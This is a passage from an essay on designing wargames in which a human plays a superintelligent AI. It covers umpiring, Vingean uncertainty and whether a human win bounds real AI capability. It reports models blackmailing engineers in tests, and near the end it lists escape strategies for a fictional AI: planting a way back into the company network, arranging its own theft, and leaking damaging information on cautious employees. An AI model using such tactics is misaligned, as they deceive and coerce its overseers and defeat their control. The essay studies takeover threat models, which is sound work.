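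A designer could write goal cards in the same way. If a company rewards its AI for research reports that engineers approve, one card might tell the player to get reports approved by any means, and another to make the engineers feel that the research is going well. The cards would still reflect the designer's judgement, but other people could check each goal against the training method that supposedly produced it.

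Thorstad is sceptical that these examples say much about advanced AI, because the systems in them were very simple. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would infect everyone alive with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Language models understand such goals much better than the agent with the bucket did.

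That is a fair reason to leave the crudest villains off the list, but it doesn't show what an AI would do with real power. A model that can explain why something is wrong may still do it, as Anthropic found when models resorted to blackmail in its tests. Thorstad himself notes that an AI that wanted to disempower people would have no reason to admit it. So the folder should contain what models did when they had tools and a job, with less weight on what they said when asked.

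Players may also be able to rely on their own reactions a little more than Bostrom expected. He thought an AI could inherit human motives if its makers copied a human brain, but that otherwise it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal than one with humanlike values. Developers have since trained their most capable AIs on enormous amounts of human writing. These AIs often respond in recognisably human ways, although it is unclear how deep the resemblance goes.

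This evidence goes out of date quickly. A player who prepared in the summer of 2025 would have learned that Claude models sometimes blackmailed engineers in tests, but by the end of that year the newest models had stopped doing so in those tests. The evidence also comes from models weaker than the one in the scenario. Past behaviour is a decent guide to what an army will do partly because an army doesn't become several times more intelligent between turns, as the AI in a scenario might.

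### Expecting a win without predicting the moves

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. According to a passage quoted in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, the editor John Campbell rejected his attempt with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers face this problem whenever they imagine an intelligence greater than their own.

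Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, uses Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, to explain the difficulty. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't predict each move, but they knew it was trying to win, and they could be much more confident about the result of a game than about the next move.

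Yudkowsky makes the same point about a human player in *Belief in Intelligence*. He writes that he is not good enough at chess to tell Kasparov from a lesser grandmaster by looking at the board. If he tried to guess either player's next move, he would choose the best move he could find, so his guess would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is stronger affects only how he expects the game to end.

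Arbital describes a hypothetical chess program called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities an observer would assign to Deep Blue's possible moves. The observer would expect the same thing from either program on any single turn, but over a whole game Deep Blue would win and RandomBlue would play about as badly as the observer. A person playing a superintelligence is in much the same position as RandomBlue. Each move may look like something a superintelligence would do, but the player's own ability limits the plan as a whole.

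The difference between Deep Blue and RandomBlue is clearest when they make surprising moves. If Deep Blue makes a move that looks bad, its opponent should worry, because the program has probably calculated something the opponent missed, whereas the opponent can relax if the move is RandomBlue's. When the AI player in a wargame proposes a strange plan, the umpire has to decide whether it is brilliant or just bad. The player's choices stop mattering if the umpire assumes that every strange plan is secretly brilliant, but if the umpire judges the plan on its merits, the AI is only as clever as the player and the umpire.

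The players in the Washington game took the first approach when they reviewed their position at the end. According to *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, they had unplugged the servers but agreed that the escaped AI would probably find a way to expand its power, possibly through "something we'd never even think of". This is like expecting Kasparov to win at chess, except that Kasparov has won a great many games and no superintelligence has a record of escaping from anything. Playing the game added no new reasons to those the players already had for their belief.

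Vinge's argument also doesn't imply that a cleverer player always wins. Arbital makes an exception for situations so simple and closed that people already know the best move. No player, however intelligent, can beat a careful adult at noughts and crosses. A few of the humans' options in a wargame may be nearly as simple and closed, such as keeping a model on a computer with no connection to anything else. Most aren't, because they depend on hundreds of people following instructions.

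### Making up for the player's limits

The simplest remedy is for the umpire to grant the AI powers that its player doesn't have. The player says the AI will try to persuade the president or break into a bank, and the umpire decides the odds of success. This is quick and works for any kind of ability, but it makes the AI exactly as capable as the umpire believes it would be. Writing the powers down before play would make the umpire's assumptions easier to see, and running the same scenario with weaker and stronger versions of the AI could show roughly how capable it has to be before the humans start to lose.

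Some predictions are impossible for any intelligence. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, from the research group AI Impacts, calculates that uncertainty about a ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After twelve bounces, an error the width of an atom has grown about 244 million times, to a couple of centimetres, so no intelligence could predict the thirteenth bounce from measurements that are only accurate to an atom's width. An umpire should therefore reject an AI player's claim to have foreseen exactly how a riot in three weeks' time will unfold. But a plan that adapts to events doesn't need such a prediction, just as a pinball player who can tilt the table doesn't need to predict the ball's path, so an umpire can't use chaos as a reason to refuse it.

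Extra time helps with a narrower set of problems. A player who can pause the game can check a plan for mistakes, prepare three replies to a question and remember what the treasury secretary said an hour ago. But a chess beginner with a week for each move would still lose to a grandmaster with a minute. Extra time lets people make better use of the ideas they have, so it stops helping once they have nothing left to check.

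Adding players brings in more ideas. Conversable Economist quotes Schelling's "impossibility theorem", that a person cannot list the things that would never occur to them. His solution was to involve somebody else, since different things occur to different people. This works well when the adversary is human, because a second player can think of moves that the first missed and that a real enemy might make. But a superintelligence might have ideas that would occur to nobody. Schelling's theorem applies to groups too, so inviting more people, even a large online audience, adds more plans but not the ones that none of them would think of.

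Hidden information is an underrated remedy because it gives the AI player an advantage without any rulings. The player can be allowed to read the human teams' notes, listen to their private meetings and see every card, while the humans learn about the AI only from what it does. The Royal Navy's wartime games similarly hid the U-boats' tracks from the escort commanders. An average player who knows what everyone else is planning can look uncannily intelligent. This advantage is also fairly realistic for an AI that runs the company's email. But hidden information doesn't represent an AI that invents a new technology or understands people better than they understand themselves, and it is unfair if the scenario gives the AI no way to obtain the information.

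The player could also get help from a real AI. A language model can suggest dozens of plans in a few minutes and has some knowledge of nearly every field that an AI might exploit, from power grids to contract law. The player can discard the silly plans and keep the AI's goal in mind. The designer who criticised The Endgame doubted in *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* that 50 copies of Claude could replace the human players, because the exercise is about people who are not fully rational. That is a good reason to have people play the human roles, but it hardly applies to the AI role.

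A model giving such help may suggest the same plans as everyone else if it learned about rogue AIs from the same stories. The advantage also disappears if the human teams can use the model too. It is also harder to tell whether the help has worked, because nobody has experience with a superintelligence to compare the play against. In the National Security Institute's Arctic game, specialists could compare the AI's behaviour with Russia's.

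Organisers can also create a gap in ability by making the AI player's opponents weaker. Kokotajlo's StarCraft idea in *Two AI-risk-related game design ideas* did something similar by matching ordinary players with a stranger from a higher level. In a tabletop exercise, experienced hackers and negotiators could play the AI against volunteers who know little about either field. Organisers would then see how people try to control someone who is actually more skilled than they are, and which precautions work. Nobody knows whether the same precautions would work against a much larger gap, but any that failed against a clever human would be poor protection against a cleverer AI.

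Players may not enjoy facing a superhuman AI. One reader of Kokotajlo's proposal thought it would be hard to simulate an adversary smarter than the players, and that succeeding would spoil the game because losing isn't fun. Another replied that a game nobody can lose is really a toy. Organisers who want people to come back will be tempted to keep the AI beatable, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from how often it loses.

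### Whether a human win sets a minimum

Adler thought that all of the plans in the exercise were probably worse than those of a real superintelligence. But even a poor imitation could be informative. If an ordinary person playing the AI can beat the humans, a real superintelligence should have at least as good a chance of beating them, since it could use the same plan or find a better one.

The reasoning holds only if the plan would work in reality for the same reasons it worked in the game. Suppose the player's plan has three steps and the umpire gives each an 80% chance, so the plan succeeds about half the time. If the real chance of each step is 40%, the figure is only about 6%. An umpire who is somewhat too generous about each step can be far too generous about the whole plan, and then the player's win no longer sets a minimum.

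The human side has to be realistic as well. Beating a player acting as president with half an hour and no staff shows little about beating a government. Real governments are also slower and more divided than a few volunteers around a table, so an exercise could either understate or overstate how well a government would respond.

A real AI might also be worse than the player at something the plan requires. A reader of AI 2027 asked why Agent-4, which handles its company's cybersecurity, doesn't do more to protect itself in the ending where the company shuts it down. One of the organisers suggested that it might be excellent at AI research but not nearly as good at office politics. A player who wins by charming the board of directors may be relying on a skill that such an AI lacks. The minimum also applies only to an AI that wants to take over, so it can't settle Thorstad's doubts about whether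 many would.

Organisers who want a reliable minimum should therefore limit the AI player to things that people can already do, such as sending emails, hiring contractors and using known software flaws. Where they can, they should have the player attempt these actions instead of rolling a die, for example by having a skilled hacker attack a copy of the real system. They can test persuasion without an umpire too, as Yudkowsky did in games where he played an AI confined to a text channel and tried to talk another person into letting it out. Such an exercise represents a superintelligence very badly, but a win by the AI player is much harder to dismiss.

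A loss is much less informative, however carefully the organisers set up the game, because it shows only that the humans could stop the plans this player thought of. After the organiser suggested that Agent-4's abilities might be uneven, the reader of AI 2027, who had not played a turn, listed several things the AI could have done beforehand. It could have planted a way back into the company's network, let a competitor steal a copy of it in what looked like an ordinary theft, or leaked damaging information about the employees who wanted to slow down. The organiser thought these strategies were plausible, though perhaps riskier than the reader supposed, and admitted that none of them had come up in the project's wargames, possibly because the players lacked imagination.
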